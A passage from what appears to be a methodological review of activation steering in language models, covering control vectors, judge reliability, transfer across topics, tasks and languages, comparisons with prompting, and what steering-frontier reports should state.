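The real vectors changed behaviour by an average of 12.4 points in the intended direction, while each kind of control averaged close to zero. Opposite effects cancel in an average, so a more informative measure is how often the real vector beat nearly all of its 20 controls. Of the 109 settings, it did so in 105 against random vectors of the same length, 92 against vectors matched on next-token probabilities, and only 79 against shuffled vectors.

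Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, offer an explanation for the weaker result with shuffled vectors. Shuffling is supposed to destroy the connection between the vector and the behaviour, but the shuffled vector often still points along the same line as the real one. Suppose every pair of examples differs in exactly the same direction. Swapping labels at random then adds and subtracts copies of one vector, and the result has a cosine of 1 or −1 with the original, unless it is zero. In general, the typical size of the cosine is approximately

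(typical part of a pair's difference along the real vector) / (typical length of a pair's difference)

Using more pairs doesn't reduce it, because the shuffled vector gets shorter at the same rate as its part along the real vector.

In a test of a steering vector meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3 14B, a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four had a stronger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Because shuffled vectors can be this similar to the real one, beating them is a harder test than it seems, and failing to beat them all doesn't show that the real vector is no better than chance.

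They also tested 320 vectors drawn at random from the whole activation space and 320 drawn from the eight directions in which activations varied most. They scaled all 960 vectors so that each changed next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The table groups the vectors by their cosine with the real vector and gives each group's average effect as a share of the real vector's effect.

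| Cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction matters, since opposite vectors have opposite effects. But vectors at right angles to the real steering vector still produced over a quarter of its effect, and those with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it produced almost three quarters. If this holds more widely, many quite different vectors change a behaviour by similar amounts, so it may be possible to find one with smaller side effects. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested the vectors on one behaviour at one layer of one model, and did not compare their effects on safety or capability.

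Raj's controls show that the behavioural gain depends on the direction, but Raj didn't measure how the controls affected MMLU or GSM8K scores. A random vector of the same length might reduce capability just as much, in which case the loss would come from the size of the shift and not from a shared direction.

### From multiple choice to written answers

Raj's main scores come from two-way choices. In use, a model writes its own answer, so Raj also collected written answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model scored the behaviour from 0 to 4, without labels showing which answers came from steered models.

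| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal worked, but steering towards it did not make the models refuse more in their written answers. The refusal score fell slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51, which could well be chance. For a developer who wants to make a model safer, the failure to increase refusal is the most worrying result in the study, because the multiple-choice scores did not predict it.

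Raj let unfinished written answers run to 4,096 tokens and excluded a prompt if any of its three versions still hadn't stopped. This removed 12 of 288 prompts, all for Llama 3.1. Seven of the model's 24 refusal prompts failed when Raj steered it away from refusal, and five of its 24 hallucination prompts failed when Raj steered it towards hallucination. The averages above leave out these failures, so they make steering look somewhat better than it was.

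Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, and a judge can fail such a check. Luo, Liang and Xuan had three people rate 1,368 answers and found that their judge model agreed with the raters too poorly to use. Agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80 minimum that the researchers had set in advance.

Their experiment also shows how a multiple-choice score can mislead. To test a vector against flattery, they wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A truthful model should correct the first user and agree with the second. They tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with two ways of scoring fixed answers. In all four cases, steering made the model favour the truth more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model favour the truth less when the user was right, so the vector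 had mostly made the model more likely to disagree.

Only a score for Qwen avoided this problem. But when people rated the written answers, the vector had mainly helped DeepSeek instead. Steering barely improved Qwen, while DeepSeek corrected 17 percentage points more of the users who were wrong and stayed about as accurate with those who were right.

Hundia and colleagues had the same problem with a geometric measure. In multiple-choice tests, it clearly tracked which individual questions steering would succeed on, but the relationship did not hold up in less controlled tests.

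### Other topics and other tasks

Steering weakens when the topic changes, but it can still work. Raj made flattery vectors from users' opinions about language research and tested them on political opinions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in nine. On the new topic, vectors that had clearly worked on their original one typically kept a little under half of their effect.

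In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?", choosing the settings that had the strongest effect while keeping the text coherent. They then used the same settings on different tasks, writing summaries and emails with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

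Many of the styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headings transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Subbiah and colleagues used one judge and scale for the short questions and another for the summaries and emails. They had also tuned each vector on only five questions at a time, so selection bias could be large.

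Writing style is very different from refusal, but steering either one raises the same practical problem. If a vector's effect depends on the task, a steering strength on the frontier for short questions may be too weak for long documents, or strong enough to cause damage without the intended benefit.

### Does prompting beat steering?

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods with their test suite, SteerScope. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without larger combined side effects. They tested most steering methods at a range of strengths. In their simple prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction to include the target concept, and they put it before the request.

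The result shows only that no steering method dominates prompting. Several methods express the concept more strongly than the prompt does, so prompting doesn't dominate them either. A-PSR, for example, raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a combined side effect of 0.12. The prompt doesn't reach that level of expression, so both can be on the frontier. Weak steering could also be on it, at the low-expression end, and some weak settings even improved scores unrelated to the concept.

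It also depends on how Yang and colleagues compute the eleven losses that they average. Each one is

loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

with the sign reversed for measures such as attack success, where lower is better.

Averaging can hide a serious failure. A safety team would reject a method that raised attack success by 50 points and changed nothing else, but the method's combined side effect would be only 0.5/11 ≈ 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's.

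Dividing by the range of the scale also gives some measures more influence than others. A model whose fluency falls from 2 to 0 loses the full 1.0 on that measure. If its MMLU score falls from 60% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, it loses only 0.35, so losing all of its measured knowledge counts about a third as much as losing all of its fluency.

To check the weighting, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often no other tested method and strength dominated the prompt. This held in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model when all sets of weights were equally likely, but in only 89% and 92% when most of the weight fell on a few measures. The conclusion is robust for a developer who cares about all the measures roughly equally. A developer who cares mainly about two or three side effects has a better chance of finding a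 steering method that beats the prompt, and has reason to compare those measures directly.

The choice of steering targets limits what the results show about safety. The 500 concepts come from a list of autoencoder features and cover general subjects in text, code and mathematics. A prompt can easily get a model to mention a subject. Getting it to refuse a disguised harmful request is different, because the attacker also writes part of the prompt and can try to override the instruction. SteerScope measures attack success only as a side effect of steering towards other targets, so it doesn't show whether prompting or steering is the better defence.

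### The same strength in other languages

Yang and colleagues also chose one strength per method on English prompts and then used it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for three methods, with concept gain and loss of relevance on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows how much of the gain in AxBench's overall score remained in the other languages.

| Model | Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, others | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, others | Overall gain kept |
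|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

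The intended effect carried over to other languages better than the quality of the answers did. With difference in means, the 2B model expressed the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but its answers lost more than twice as much relevance. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare on this model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and nine reduced fluency more.

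A developer who checked only that steering still worked in Korean would miss this. The strength that gave an acceptable trade-off in English may be too high in other languages, where a lower one might make the trade-off acceptable again. Yang and colleagues kept the strength fixed, so their results don't show the best trade-off possible in each language.

### One setting under changed prompts

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests one frozen setting per method and gives it a pass or fail on three criteria. Steering must change the behaviour enough on ordinary prompts, lower average capability by no more than 2 points, and keep at least 80% of its score when the wording or format changes. These changes include giving the model a role, relabelling options A and B as 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

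The refusal experiment compared contrastive activation addition with a method based on a linear classifier, on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first criterion. Contrastive activation addition met the capability limit on every model, while the classifier method met it on none. Only one combination passed the third criterion.

The idea of judging a setting by its worst result is useful, because averages can hide a collapse. On Llama 2 13B, the classifier method kept 98% of its score on average but only 65% in the worst case. The way Ding and colleagues calculate retention is less convincing. These are their refusal scores for contrastive activation addition, given as the probability of the target answer in a two-way choice:

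| Model | Ordinary prompts | Base64 | Retained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma 7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

Guessing gives 0.50, so all four models were at chance level with Base64. Gemma passed because its score was the lowest to begin with and had the least room to fall. Retention also doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one on the same encoded question. Models this small may be unable to read Base64, in which case the drop is weak evidence about steering. Measuring the gain over the unsteered model separately for each kind of prompt would avoid both problems.

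The benchmark's fixed setting also makes it hard to tell whether the failures are limits of a method. Ding and colleagues chose each strength for its effect on behaviour, without limiting capability loss. The classifier method might well have met the 2-point limit at a lower strength. Ding and colleagues say that one setting doesn't capture the full frontier.

### What a frontier report should state

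Someone who wants to check a claimed frontier, or compare it with another, needs to know these things:

- **The allowed interventions.** These include the model, vectors, layers, strengths and conditions, and whether the unsteered model and a good prompt are among the options.
- **What each set of data was for.** The paper should state which examples made the vector, which chose the layer and strength, and which produced the final scores. It should also give any limits, weights and reference points, and say whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the results.
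- **Every setting tested.** The dominated settings show how large the search was, and therefore how much selection bias to expect. Scores for the unsteered model on the same prompts are essential.
- **Separate scores.** A combined score can accompany the results for plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests and capability, but it can't replace them. At least one capability test should play no part in choosing the setting.
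- **Written answers.** People should rate a sample of them to check any judge model. The paper should count garbled and unfinished answers and explain how they affect the scores.
- **Matched controls.** Random vectors with the same length, or the same effect on next-token probabilities, need testing for side effects as well as for the intended effect. If the controls include shuffled vectors, their cosines with the real one belong in the paper.
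- **Results on new data.** For each frozen setting, the paper should give the size of the test, the measured change and its interval, so that readers can tell a broken limit from an inconclusive test. Failed settings belong in the results too.
- **Individual results and random seeds.** Totals alone don't allow the prompt-by-prompt comparisons that detect small differences. Saved records also allow checks that nobody planned. Luo, Liang and Xuan measured the cosines of their shuffled vectors only after the main analysis, and could do so because they had kept the seed that generated all 960 control vectors.
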